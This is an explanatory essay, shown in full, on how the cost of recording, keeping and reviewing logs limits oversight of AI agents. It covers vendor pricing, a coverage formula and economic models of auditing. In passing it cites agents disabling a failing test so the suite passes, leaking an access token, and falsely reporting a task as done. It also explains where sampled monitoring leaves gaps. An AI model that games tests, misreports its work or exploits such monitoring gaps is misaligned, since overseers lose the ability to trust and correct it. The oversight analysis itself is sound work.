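# How the cost of logging shapes which AI agent actions can be overseen

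## What agent logs record and why oversight depends on them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by using tools. It reads mail, searches databases, edits files and spends money, choosing each step based on what the previous one returned. Agent logs are the records it leaves behind. Engineers use them to find faults, while auditors, courts and people harmed by an agent use them to find out what it did and whether it should have.

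Agents of this kind are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes personal assistants that notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or start a refund request once the user approves. Much of their appeal is that nobody has to watch them work. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call the result a "reduced-supervision paradox", in which people see fewer of an agent's steps as it becomes more useful, and more of the checking falls to the software around it. A user who comes back an hour later can't stop a bad step that has already happened, and has only the result and whatever the log holds to review.

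Investigators depend less on logs with older software, because programmers write its behavior in advance and investigators can read the code. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) points out that an agent's behavior takes shape while it runs, so its steps matter as well as its final output. The log may be the only record of those steps, because running the agent again may not reproduce them. The agent may act differently the second time, and the text that misled it may be gone. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, warns that manipulated context may exist only briefly, before or during a run.

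### One run and its events

A clerk might ask an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The agent finds the invoice in the mailbox, looks the supplier up in the company database, sends the payment and reports back. A log can record each step the agent takes, such as a model call, a tool call or a file change, as an event. This run would produce eight events in the layout that OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates.

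| Event | The bare record | What the content would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The whole run | agent name, start and end time | the clerk's request |
| 2. Model call: search the mailbox | model name, token counts, duration | instructions to the model and its reply |
| 3. Tool call: read mailbox | tool name, duration, any error | search terms, text of the invoice email |
| 4. Model call: look up the supplier | as for event 2 | as for event 2, plus the email |
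| 5. Tool call: query database | as for event 3 | the query and the rows it returned |
| 6. Model call: pay | as for event 2 | everything so far, and the decision |
| 7. Tool call: send payment | as for event 3 | amount, account number, bank's confirmation |
| 8. Model call: report back | as for event 2 | the message to the clerk |

The linked events of one run, from the request to the final result, make up a trace. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many logging tools share. According to its introductory guide, *Traces*, every event carries an identifier for the trace, an identifier of its own, and the identifier of its parent event, except the root event, which represents the whole run and has no parent. A program can use these identifiers to sort the records into a tree even if several machines wrote them. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, uses a similar method.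 According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, all events that follow from a single prompt share an identifier, and the events also show whether a person approved each tool action or the agent started it under existing permissions.

The links between log records can be incomplete. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) presents a system in which five agents each write their own log, so anyone following one request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached.

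The material in the right-hand column of the table can be the only evidence of fraud. Suppose the invoice email was a forgery that contained a thief's account number. The bare records of that run would look like those of an honest one, with a mailbox search, a database query, a payment and no errors. Only the text of the email and the account number would distinguish the two. Storing the actual prompts, outputs and tool results is called content capture, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves it off by default. According to *Agent System Operations* (2026), a fixed schema largely determines what conventional services pass to each other, whereas an agent composes its inputs and outputs afresh at each step, so an investigator can infer much less from the name of the call.

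An agent's final response cannot replace its trace. *A²E* (2026), which describes an auditing tool, notes that traces contain information that cannot be recovered from the final response alone. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give examples of problems that a completed task can hide, such as an agent leaking an access token into a log or disabling a failing test so that the whole suite passes.

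### From record to oversight

Checking the clerk's payment requires four things. The software must record the payment, and the record must contain enough detail to judge it. The company must keep the record until someone asks for it, so the check depends on retention, which is how long a record is kept before deletion. Finally, a person or a model must review the record, which means reading it and judging whether the action was acceptable. An action is overseeable if someone entitled to check it can still reconstruct and judge it.

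Real systems have gaps at each of these points. Anthropic's office agent exports no events until an administrator supplies an address to send them to. Automatic recording tools can miss tool calls that a developer's own code carries out, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add those records by hand. Agentverse, a platform that hosts other people's agents, offers only a rolling window of recent log entries with no searchable history, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). Min and colleagues judged it too expensive to have a person or a model read all 252,557 of their sessions from deployed agents. Their system first scans the sessions with ordinary code, and a cheap model then reads only the candidates the scan finds. The system does not cover misbehavior that leaves no sign for the code to find.

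Anyone looking for the forged invoice will miss it if the record of it was never made, was deleted, or was never read. The only practical difference is that someone can still read an unread record while it exists, whereas no later spending can bring back a record that was deleted or never made.

Coverage puts a number on this. It is the share of a class of actions that is recorded, still kept when needed, and open to review, where "open to review" means that a reviewer will in fact get to it:

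coverage = *r* × *k* × *v*

Here *r* is the share of actions with a usable record, content included, *k* is the share of those records that still exist when someone needs them, and *v* is the share of the surviving records that reviewers read. Suppose the clerk's company makes 1,000 agent payments, with *r* at 0.9, *k* at 0.5 and *v* at 0.1. Then 900 payments have a usable record, 450 of those records survive, and reviewers read 45, so coverage is 4.5%. Multiplying the shares gives the exact coverage only because each share is measured on what the previous step left. A company that measured the three shares over different sets of actions could not simply multiply them.

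Coverage can never be larger than its smallest factor, and improving the other factors does little. If the company recorded every payment, coverage would rise from 4.5% to 5%. If it read twice as many of the records it has, coverage would rise to 9%. A firm that says it "logs everything" is therefore describing only one of the three factors. Each coverage figure also applies to one class of actions, and an average over several classes can mislead. For example, if a firm read the record of every large payment but of no outgoing email, the average would be wrong for both classes.

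### Who needs the log, and for what

Engineers use logs to find where a run slowed down or failed. Durations and error codes are enough for many faults, but harder ones require the full sequence of steps and the state of the system at the time. Security staff need current warning signs, such as which files an agent touched and who approved the access. They need much more detail after an incident, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping each component's inputs and outputs, since the cause may lie in a filter or in the code that parses the model's replies rather than in the model.

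According to Shi and DiFranzo, auditors need to know where the data came from, which version of the policy was in force, what permissions the agent held and what decisions it took. Courts and regulators may also want the reasons for a decision, which a log of timings and error codes does not contain, however complete it is. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) cites a 2023 circular from the US consumer finance regulator, under which a lender that uses AI may take its reasons from a sample form only if they accurately reflect the factors it relied on.

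The people harmed by an agent may need the least information. Shi and DiFranzo list the action that involved them, the authority the agent claimed, the organization responsible and a way to get a correction. But they are also in the worst position to get this information, because the log belongs to someone else and they may not know that an agent was involved. Delay can also make it harder to get, because finding delayed or diffuse effects may require keeping logs for extended periods, according to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024).

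One log can therefore give different people different coverage. If the real supplier complains that no money arrived, a reviewer can go straight to the right run. The share read is then close to 1, and the chance that a usable record exists is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If nobody complains, only routine review can catch the bad payment, and the chance of that is 4.5% if reviewers pick records at random.

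These needs can also conflict. A full trace may expose personal data or trade secrets, while a short summary may omit the evidence someone needs to dispute a decision. Shi and DiFranzo would give each audience its own view, tied to the same underlying record. But they caution against treating the record as all that accountability requires. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agent systems they examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, 2 a way to recover from a wrong action, and 1 a way to contest one. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and the count would miss undisclosed controls, so it does not measure how common those remedies are in practice. It is still a warning that high log coverage lets someone find a forged invoice but does not recover the money.

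The 2026 Singapore Consensus probably offers the fullest guidance on what agent logs should contain of any document with broad international backing. It came out of a meeting that May of AI developers, academics, government institutes and civil society groups. Its companion report on agents lists auditability among ten principles, meaning that authorized parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and the influence of information it retrieved. Users should have an interface for inspecting what the agent did on their behalf. Firms that deploy agents should protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts on them. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the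 layer that coordinates them must keep the audit trail coherent.

That standard covers both columns of the table above for all eight events, plus some material the table leaves out. It is demanding, and the amount it covers grows with every step an agent takes.

### Fixed and marginal cost

Some of the cost of logging is fixed. A firm has to choose its tools, add the recording code and write rules about who may see which records, and it pays for this whether its agents run ten times or ten million. The marginal cost is the cost of recording, keeping or reviewing one more event or run. With a fixed cost *F*, a marginal cost *m* per event and *n* events, the total is *F* + *mn* and the average per event is *F*/*n* + *m*, which approaches *m* as *n* grows. Fixed cost therefore mostly affects whether a firm keeps logs at all, while marginal cost affects how much it records, how long it keeps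 the records and how many it reads.

Agent runs produce many events, which makes *n* large. *Agent Tracing with OpenTelemetry (2026)*, a guide from the software vendor Morph, roughly estimates that an ordinary web request yields a handful of events and an agent loop yields hundreds. Research measurements are broadly consistent with this estimate. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) puts a typical run at tens to a few hundred events, with 64 for a representative database assistant. In the sessions that Min and colleagues collected, the coding agent Claude Code averaged 52.4 tool calls per session and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw averaged 22.2. If those averages hold for the whole collection, the two agents made nearly 7.9 million tool calls in six weeks. Some sessions are much longer. In one of the longest in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of extended programming work, the agent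 took more than 1,000 steps.

The events can also get bigger as a run goes on. At each call the model usually receives the conversation so far, and a logger that captures content may store all of it every time. If each step adds *s* kilobytes to the conversation, then *n* model calls leave *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes of recorded input. Ten calls leave 55*s* kilobytes and a hundred leave 5,050*s*, about 92 times as much. A logger can avoid this by storing only what is new at each step, and software differs a lot in that respect. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) gave seven agent frameworks the same task of three file reads and one answer, with 182.7 kilobytes of material to read. The framework that stored the least used 188 kilobytes, and the one that stored the most used 1,254. LangGraph, in the middle of the range, more than doubled its storage when the tool calls came one at a time, because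 it saved a checkpoint after every step. Good engineering could remove some of this storage, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* still lists reducing the volume while preserving the information in a tamper-resistant form as an open research problem.

Each additional agent run adds review work that conventional software mostly avoids. An engineer who maintains a web service can wait for an error code and read only the records around it. The payment to the thief produced no error code, so finding it requires someone to read the records of runs that look normal.

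A firm that cannot afford to record, keep and read everything has to leave something out. If it chose what to leave out at random, the 45 payments that reviewers read would still give a rough but unbiased estimate of how often payments go wrong. But there is little reason to expect the choice to be random, because a long run costs more to record than a short one, full content costs more to store than a bare entry, and a firm has reasons to care about some actions more than others.

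## What it costs to record, keep and review one agent run

How much a firm leaves out of its records depends on prices, and recording a run costs far less than reading it. Suppose an agent run leaves 1 MB of records. The first charge is for ingestion, or taking the records into a logging system. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, charged $0.50 per gigabyte for this in October 2026, according to its price list, *Amazon CloudWatch*, so ingesting the run costs about $0.0005. If a model then reviews the run by reading 100,000 tokens (the word fragments used for billing) at $1 per million, the review costs $0.10, or 200 times as much as ingestion. A person paid $60 an hour who spends five minutes on the same run costs $5, or 10,000 times as much as ingestion.

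Only the first of those prices comes from a price list. The $1 and the $60 are round assumptions, and an expensive model or a lawyer would cost several times more. Specialized services for agents charge much more than $0.0005 to record a run. Such differences would change the gaps between the three figures, but only extreme ones would change their order.

### Taking records in, keeping them and finding them

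Storage is the cheapest part of the AWS bill. DevToCash's *Build a CloudWatch Logs Cost Agent* (2026), a guide to cutting these bills, calls it a rounding error next to ingestion. AWS charges $0.03 per gigabyte per month after compression, and its worked examples assume that 30 GB of logs shrink to 6 GB. At that ratio, a gigabyte of original records costs $0.006 a month to keep, and storing it would take 83 months, nearly seven years, to cost as much as ingesting it.

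An AWS customer therefore saves little by deleting old logs and much more by writing fewer of them. In the coverage formula, this pricing gives the customer a reason to lower *r*, the share of actions recorded, but little reason to lower *k*, the share of records that survive.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has the opposite price structure. Its service for agents charges for each model call and keeps the records for 15 days. Langfuse, a competitor, checked Datadog's prices in September 2026 and listed $3.50 for every 10,000 additional model calls on an annual contract, plus $4.00 per 10,000 to keep the records for 90 days. Keeping a record for 90 days therefore costs more than making it, and a Datadog customer who wants to save money has a reason to let *k* fall.

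Searching logs also costs money. A logging service usually indexes its records so that searches can find the right ones quickly, and some services include the charge for this in the ingestion price. AWS also charges $0.005 per gigabyte scanned in a search, according to DevToCash. One search through a terabyte of logs therefore costs about $5, compared with $500 to ingest them. That is cheap when investigating a supplier's complaint about a missing payment, but if a dashboard repeats the search every time it refreshes, a hundred refreshes cost as much as the ingestion.

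### What the price is charged on

Services built for agents rarely charge by the gigabyte. LangSmith, a tracing service from the software company LangChain, charges per trace, regardless of what the trace contains. As of December 3, 2026, LangChain's *Pricing* lists a team plan at $39 per user per month, with 10,000 traces included and pay-as-you-go rates beyond that.

Guides give different prices for each additional trace. *LangSmith pricing at a glance (June 2026)* gives $2.50 per thousand. CostBench's *All LangSmith Plans & Pricing*, checked in late October, and a Langfuse comparison, checked in November, both give $5 per thousand. The June guide also describes a 400-day retention option that LangChain has since shortened to 180 days, so LangChain most likely changed its prices in between. The figures here use the later price of $0.005 per trace.

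Langfuse, an open-source rival to LangSmith, charges by the event. Its *Pricing* lists the trace itself, each step inside it and each score a reviewer attaches as one unit each. After the first 100,000 units a month, the next 900,000 cost $8 per 100,000, and the rate falls in stages to $6 for customers above 50 million. Datadog also charges by the event but counts only calls to a model, so tool calls are free.

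The table applies these rates to a thousand runs of three sizes. The short run is the clerk's invoice payment, with eight events. The middle one has 64 events, like the database assistant's run, and the long one has 1,000. The sizes in megabytes are assumptions, as is the rule that half of all events are model calls. The figures leave out free allowances, monthly plan fees and volume discounts.

| Service and what it charges for | 1,000 short runs (8 events, 0.05 MB each) | 1,000 middle runs (64 events, 1 MB each) | 1,000 long runs (1,000 events, 20 MB each) |
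|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, per gigabyte | $0.025 | $0.50 | $10 |
| LangSmith, per trace | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Langfuse, per event | $0.64 | $5.12 | $80 |
| Datadog, per model call | $1.40 | $11.20 | $175 |

Per-gigabyte prices make content expensive. If a bare entry with names, times and token counts takes half a kilobyte, the 64 events of the middle run take 32 KB without content and 1 MB with it. A customer who turns off content capture therefore saves about 97% of the ingestion bill. But doing so also removes the text of the invoice email, which was the only evidence of the forgery. Software that stores the whole conversation again at every model call makes content even more expensive to log.

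With per-event pricing, long runs cost the most. Langfuse tells customers that the main way to reduce their bill is to send fewer billable units, which in practice means recording fewer steps or fewer runs. Datadog's pricing is better for oversight in one respect, because customers save nothing by leaving out tool calls, which are how the agent acts on the outside world, such as by sending a payment.

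Per-trace pricing makes it expensive to record many short runs. Recording a thousand invoice payments costs about eight times as much on LangSmith as on Langfuse, while recording a thousand long runs costs a sixteenth as much. A firm could cut its LangSmith bill by combining several small tasks into one trace, but each task would then be harder to find.

Sellers' price comparisons depend heavily on the run length they assume. For five users and 500,000 traces a month with ten steps each, Langfuse estimates its own bill at $621 and LangSmith's at $3,895. Langfuse acknowledges that the gap narrows as the number of steps per trace grows. At the same list prices, Langfuse would cost about $2,400 with 64 steps per trace and about $30,600 with 1,000, while LangSmith's bill would stay the same. Langfuse would then cost nearly eight times as much as LangSmith at 1,000 steps.

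These prices depend only loosely on the cost of disks. AWS charges $5 per million traces for its general tracing tool, a thousandth of LangSmith's rate, although that tool serves ordinary web requests and does a different job. Pydantic, which sells a competing service, compares its own $2 per million records with Datadog's $350 per million model calls. The comparison exaggerates the gap because Datadog doesn't charge for other records, but if half of all records are model calls, Datadog still charges almost ninety times as much. Customers of the specialized services pay mostly for software that displays a run as a tree, searches it and tests it. A firm that wanted only a record it could open after a complaint could buy one for much less.

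### Paying a model or a person to read

LangChain's Tuned Evaluators product uses a model to check a trace for signs that the agent made an error. Each check costs $0.015, three times the price of recording the trace. Checking each of the 500,000 traces in Langfuse's example once would cost $7,500 a month, compared with $2,450 for recording them. By default, the check also moves the trace to longer retention, which adds $0.0025, but customers can turn this off.

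LangChain's *Data retention* explains the default by saying that the company wants to charge an order of magnitude less for traces that nobody interacts with meaningfully. At current rates, though, an ordinary trace costs $0.005 and an upgraded one $0.0075, so a firm that records a run and never looks at it still pays two-thirds of the upgraded price.

A second LangChain product, Engine, searches traces for recurring failures and proposes fixes. It runs every six hours and costs roughly $7 to $45 each time, or $840 to $5,400 over a 30-day month. At the higher amount, a firm with 500,000 traces would pay about one cent per trace. At $1 per million tokens, one cent covers 10,000 tokens of reading, so Engine could not reread every long run in full. This kind of review finds patterns across many runs but could easily miss a single payment to the wrong account.

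Other sellers charge little or nothing for the review feature, but the customer still pays for the model that does the reading. Datadog has no separate evaluation fee and bills the reviewing model's calls like any others, at $0.00035 each. Langfuse charges $0.00008 or less for the score a review produces. Both amounts are much smaller than the $0.10 that a full reread costs in the example.

Human review is the most expensive way to read the log, mainly because of the reviewer's time. LangSmith's monthly seat fee of $39 equals 39 minutes' pay for a reviewer earning $60 an hour, so anyone who reviews for longer than that each month costs more in wages than in fees. The fee matters more for people who rarely use the log. A compliance officer who opens it once a quarter costs $468 a year in seat fees, the same as an engineer who uses it daily. Langfuse charges no seat fees on its paid plans and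 advertises that reviewers cost nothing to add. Per-seat pricing gives a firm a reason to limit access to its engineers and exclude the people who would ask whether the payment was proper.

### The legal cost of holding data

A complete agent log contains whatever the agent read, which may include customers' addresses, medical details or bank accounts. LangChain's retention guide lists privacy as its first reason for deleting traces and cost as its second. It points out that laws such as the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA require organizations to delete personal data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Stored records can also leak, and someone suing the organization can use them as evidence.

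No seller lists a price for this legal exposure, but a rough calculation shows how it could cost more than storage. If a firm holds *N* runs, and a leak has probability *p* each year and would cost *D*, the expected cost is *pD*/*N* per run per year. With invented figures of a million runs, a 1% chance of a leak and a $5 million loss, that comes to $0.05. Storing 1 MB at AWS for a year costs about $0.00007, so the exposure would cost roughly 700 times as much as the storage. A firm whose agents handle only public data would face almost none of this cost, but other firms could have a strong reason to delete logs even where storage is practically free.

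Firms can reduce the exposure by paying to find and hide sensitive data. AWS charges $0.12 per gigabyte for this, and one of its pricing examples is a payment application that writes 1 GB of logs a day. The customer uses a cheaper class of logs at $0.25 per gigabyte, so the month's bill is $6.25 for ingestion, $3.60 for scanning and masking, and $0.03 for storage. Scanning and masking make up more than a third of the total. Masking can also hide evidence. A filter would hide details like the account number in the clerk's payment, and unless an authorized reviewer can reveal the number, the record no longer shows where the money went.

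A firm that sends its logs to an outside company must also consider what that company may do with them. According to Langfuse's comparison, from December 1, 2026, LangChain may train models on traces from self-serve customers who do not opt out. Two days after that date, LangChain still told customers on its pricing page that it does not use their data for training. Langfuse has an interest in the comparison, but a cautious firm might stop recording content until it had a clear answer. It could also run the logging software on its own machines, which Langfuse allows for free and LangChain offers only to customers with an enterprise contract. This replaces most of the per-run price with a fixed cost for servers and the staff who maintain them, which suits a large company better than a small one.

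### Whether logging is really expensive

Sentry, a company that sells error tracking and tracing, advises developers in *Sampling Strategies* to keep traces of 100% of agent runs, while its example code keeps only 20% of other traffic. Sentry argues that the model calls in a run cost orders of magnitude more than the trace, so dropping the trace saves almost nothing. Dropping traces also hides failures, because a firm that keeps traces of 10% of its runs cannot see 90% of its agents' failures.

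The arithmetic supports Sentry's claim for runs of moderate length. The middle run makes 32 model calls, and its conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. The average call reads about 50,000 tokens and the whole run reads about 1.6 million, which costs $1.60 at $1 per million. Recording the run costs between 0.03% and 0.7% of that on the four services in the table. Model sellers often give discounts on text that a model has already read. If these discounts cut the cost of the run by 90%, to $0.16, the most expensive service would still add only 7%.

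The argument is weaker for short runs on cheap models. If the clerk's agent makes four model calls of 3,000 tokens each, the run costs $0.012 at the same rate, and LangSmith's $0.005 charge adds about 40%. With a small model at $0.10 per million tokens, the trace would cost about four times as much as the run. A firm that handles millions of simple requests this way has good reason to object to its logging bill, although it could avoid much of the cost by switching to a service that charges by the gigabyte.

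Sentry's comparison with the high cost of models shows that a firm can afford the record, but not that the record is worth keeping. A firm that has spent $1.60 on a run has no reason to spend another cent on a trace it never expects to use. Sentry also sells tracing, so it benefits when customers keep more traces.

Many in the industry describe the problem the opposite way. In *Your AI agents are generating data you can't afford to monitor*, an opinion article for the technology site TechRadar, Mann (2026) warns of a "telemetry explosion" that could overwhelm budgets and infrastructure. (Telemetry is the data software sends out about its own operation.) Langfuse complains more narrowly that LangSmith's per-trace billing can work in a pilot but become an obstacle at full scale. Langfuse wants LangSmith's customers, so its examples favor its own prices.

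AWS charges for logs from Lambda, its service for running small pieces of code on demand. When it introduced volume discounts for these logs, it wrote that comprehensive logging "previously may have been cost-prohibitive". In its example, the bill for a customer with 60 TB of logs a month would fall from $30,000 to $12,500. AWS was advertising a price cut, so it had a reason to emphasize the old cost, but a manager would certainly notice a bill of $30,000 a month.

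For agents, the same bill looks small next to the cost of model calls. At 1 MB per run, 60 TB holds the records of 60 million runs. Even at the discounted $0.16 each, those runs would cost $9.6 million in model calls, and the original $30,000 would add 0.3%. Lambda customers mostly run ordinary software, where handling a request may cost a tiny fraction of a cent and logging can be a significant share of the total. Engineers probably learned to see full logging as a luxury from that kind of software, and they may be applying that belief to agents without recalculating the cost.

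How a firm divides its budget may explain some of the rest. DevToCash observes that nobody owns the log bill in most accounts. If one team pays for models and another for monitoring, the monitoring team can run out of money even when its bill is less than a hundredth of the model team's. The manager who decides whether to keep the logs then can't pay for them, even though the firm as a whole could.

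### Which cost binds, and for whom

The clerk's company would pay nothing to record its 1,000 agent payments. LangSmith offers 5,000 free traces a month, Langfuse 50,000 units and Datadog 40,000 model calls, and the payments would fit within any of these allowances. Its reviewers would need almost four hours to read their 45 records, at a cost of $225 in wages. Reading all 1,000 would cost $5,000. For a small firm, almost the only limits on oversight are staff time and the initial work of setting up the logging.

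Recording a million middle-sized runs a month costs between $500 and $11,200 before discounts, depending on the service. Having a model reread every run in full costs $100,000. Having a person spend five minutes on each run costs $5 million, about three times as much as the undiscounted model calls that produced the runs. Mann's headline is wrong about such a firm if it refers to collecting the data, but it is correct if monitoring includes having a person look at each run, and cheaper storage would not change that.

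Model review is the cost most likely to change this assessment. At $0.10, a full reread adds about 6% to a run that costs $1.60, which many firms could pay if they thought the reviewing model was reliable. If discounts cut the run's cost to $0.16, the reread adds over 60%, and a firm might settle for a cheaper check of only part of the record. In either case, people can read only a small selection.

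The cost of recording limits what gets logged mainly at firms that run huge numbers of short, cheap tasks on a service that charges by the trace, and in teams whose monitoring budget has not grown with their use of agents. For a hospital or a bank, legal exposure may matter more than any of the listed prices, and the content that creates it is exactly what a reviewer would need. Most other firms could afford to record their agents' runs in full. If they still leave some actions out, it is more likely because they expect too little benefit from the record than because of the price of ingestion.

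## How a firm decides which actions are worth recording

Whether an action is worth recording depends on how often it causes harm, how much the record would help, and who bears the loss. Economists have studied similar decisions by police, auditors and employers for more than fifty years, and their work helps explain which agent actions go unrecorded.

### The recording rule

For one class of action, such as outgoing emails, let *q* be the chance that any one action causes harm. When it does, the firm loses *L*, and people outside the firm lose *E*, the external harm. Let *d* be the share of the loss that a reviewed record saves, compared with having no record. If the clerk's company would recover 20% of its losses on bad payments without records and 70% with them, *d* is 0.5. Let *c* be the cost of one more reviewed record.

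A reviewed record saves the firm *qdL* on average. A firm that looks only at its own accounts therefore records the action when

*qdL* > *c*

Society as a whole gains from the record when

*qd*(*L* + *E*) > *c*

If *c* falls between the two amounts, the firm doesn't record the action, even though the record would be worth more than it costs. These omissions make up the bias in what firms record.

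The table gives invented figures for three classes. Suppose *c* is $0.10 for each, about what it costs to have a model reread a whole run.

| Class of action | *q* | *d* | *L* | *E* | Worth to the firm | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $5,000 | $0 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Outgoing emails | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $200 | $4,000 | $0.01 | $0.21 |
| File reads | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0.0005 | $0.001 |

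The company keeps records of payments because if it pays a thief, it still owes the real supplier and bears the whole loss. It doesn't keep records of emails. An agent that sends a customer's bank details to a stranger might cost the company $200 in staff time and apologies, while the customer loses $4,000. Leaving out file reads seems right for everyone, because recording them isn't worth the expense even when customers' losses are counted along with the company's.

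Across a million emails, reviewed records would cost the company $100,000 and save it $10,000, while saving outsiders $200,000. Dropping the records therefore leaves the company $90,000 better off and society $110,000 worse off. Making the company liable for the customer's loss would move the $4,000 from *E* to *L* and, in theory, close the gap between the company's interests and society's.

A modest price cut may not change what a company records. If *c* fell by half, from $0.10 to $0.05, the company would make the same three decisions. It would start recording emails only when *c* fell below $0.01. Human review costs much more. At $5 per action, none of the three classes passes either test, and a payment with the same odds would have to exceed $100,000 to be worth checking.

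A firm can also store a record and open it only after a complaint. This saves less, because the harm has already happened. If it cuts *d* for emails to 0.1, the record is worth $0.002 to the company and $0.042 to society. Storing a 1 MB run at AWS's ingestion price costs about $0.0005, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5 human review adds $0.0005, so the company would keep the record. It would not keep it at LangSmith's price of $0.005 per trace. As storage gets cheaper, the bias shifts from what firms record to what they review.

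### Records that explain other records

The rule's main weakness is that it treats each action separately. In the clerk's run, reading the mailbox did no damage, but the record of that step contains the forged email that explains the bad payment.

Suppose *d* is 0.5 for a payment when the reviewer can also see what the agent read, but only 0.1 when the reviewer sees just the payment. Dropping the reads cuts the worth of a payment record from $0.25 to $0.05, which is half its cost. The read was therefore worth $0.20, or 400 times the figure in the table. A company that judged each class separately could record neither, because neither is worth its $0.10 cost alone, even though together they cost $0.20 and are worth $0.25.

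Most file reads never lead to a payment, and the company can't tell in advance which ones will. If one in ten does, the average read is worth about $0.02. That is too little to pay for reviewing every read, but it easily covers storage, since Langfuse charges at most $0.00008 per event. Storage is enough because a reviewer who opens a suspicious payment can follow the trace back to the email. The relevant cost for a file read is therefore the cost of storing its record without reviewing it, which is far below $0.10.

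Firms also have to know *q* to apply the rule, and the log may be their only way to learn it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 emails cause harm, a company would have to review about 30,000 of them and find nothing wrong, at a cost of $3,000. A company that has never recorded its emails can't do this. If the true rate of harm were 1 in 500, a reviewed record would be worth $0.20 to the company itself, but the company could still leave its emails unrecorded for years if the customers who lost money never found out why.

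### When the record helps the other side

So far the calculation includes only a record's benefits to the firm. A record can also help an injured customer prove that the firm was responsible. Suppose the email record raises the chance that the firm has to repay the customer's $4,000 by 2.5 percentage points. This costs the firm 1/10,000 × 0.025 × $4,000, or $0.01 per email, which cancels the record's entire benefit, so the firm would have no reason to want the record even if it were free.

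Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974; first published 1968) pointed out that cash suits illegal deals better than checks because it leaves no record of the transaction, while checks suit legal deals better because they do leave one. Becker treated the growth of currency in circulation, from 5% of consumer spending in 1929 to 8% in 1965, as indirect evidence of growing crime. A law-abiding firm wants a record of its payments to show its bank, but it may be glad to have no record of its emails.

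Becker's main subject was how much a society should spend on catching offenders. American police and courts spent an average of about $500 on each reported major felony in 1965, so leaving some offenses unsolved saves real money. Becker added up the total loss from crime as

*D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*

where *O* is the number of offenses, *D* the net damage they do, and *C* the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the social cost of punishment. In it, *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* the punishment, and *b* the cost to society per unit of punishment, which is about zero for fines.

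If offenders care only about the expected penalty *pf*, a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine deters them as well as a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, and it costs much less to enforce. By this logic, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and impose enormous fines. One reason Becker gave for stopping short of that is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Another is that, in studies of seven American felonies, the probability of conviction usually affected offending more than the severity of punishment did, which he took as a sign that offenders like risk.

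Raising penalties to make up for low detection works less well for agent logs than in Becker's model. If customers trace only 1% of harmful emails to the firm, a court would have to award $400,000 for each traced email to make the firm take the $4,000 loss fully into account, and a small firm could not pay that. Unlike the offenders in Becker's model, who do not control the police, the firm also decides whether its agents' actions are recorded. A larger penalty therefore gives it more reason to prevent harmful emails, but also more reason not to record them.

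### Checking only what looks wrong

The economic argument for checking only bad results goes back to *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). In Townsend's model, an investor puts money into a business whose income only the owner can see unless someone pays for an audit. Among contracts that fix in advance which results lead to an audit, the best one requires an audit only when income is low. Otherwise the owner pays a fixed amount without an audit. An ordinary loan works this way, with bankruptcy as the audit. The arrangement also resembles insurance with a deductible, where insurers don't investigate small losses because nobody claims for them.

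Suppose the owner owes $100 and an audit costs $5. An owner who earned $150 can't gain by claiming to have earned $70, because the audit would expose the lie. An owner who earned $70 will ask for the audit, pay for it and hand over at most $65, because otherwise they would have to pay $100. Nobody needs to check a claim of success, because an owner who makes one has to pay the $100.

An AI agent gives up nothing by reporting success. The clerk's agent would report the invoice as paid even if the money had gone to a thief. Townsend's reasoning therefore doesn't support ignoring runs that appear to have gone well. It would apply better if an agent had to provide proof that is hard to fake, such as the supplier's confirmation of receipt. Townsend also found that random audits can do better than a fixed rule about which results to check.

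Checking only some tasks can also change how people work. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. If the employer pays for measured results, workers shift effort away from everything else. A fixed wage can therefore be better even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

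The same thing could happen to the staff who set up the clerk's agent. If the company rewards them for a low error rate on recorded payments, they have a reason to spend their time on payments and neglect emails. The chance of a harmful email might then rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. A record would then be worth $0.03 to the company and $0.63 to society. The company would still drop it, and the gap between the two values would have grown from $0.20 to $0.60. Leaving a class of actions out of the log can raise *q*, which is a fixed number in the recording rule.

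### Paying per audit and having a fixed budget

If reviewing an action costs *c*, a firm can always buy one more review. Many firms instead give reviewers a fixed number of hours. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows that this difference can determine whether audits work at all. The "agents" in the paper are people who apply for something, such as welfare benefits or loans, and may lie about whether they qualify.

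In one of their examples, half of the applicants are in a low category that receives 1 unit of money, and half are in a high category that receives 2. An applicant whose false claim is caught in an audit pays a penalty of 4. If the audit probability is *p*, a low applicant gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4*p* on average by lying, so lying earns more whenever *p* is below 1/4. Just above that point, everyone tells the truth, and the auditor's net gain per applicant, after paying 1 unit for each audit, jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9.

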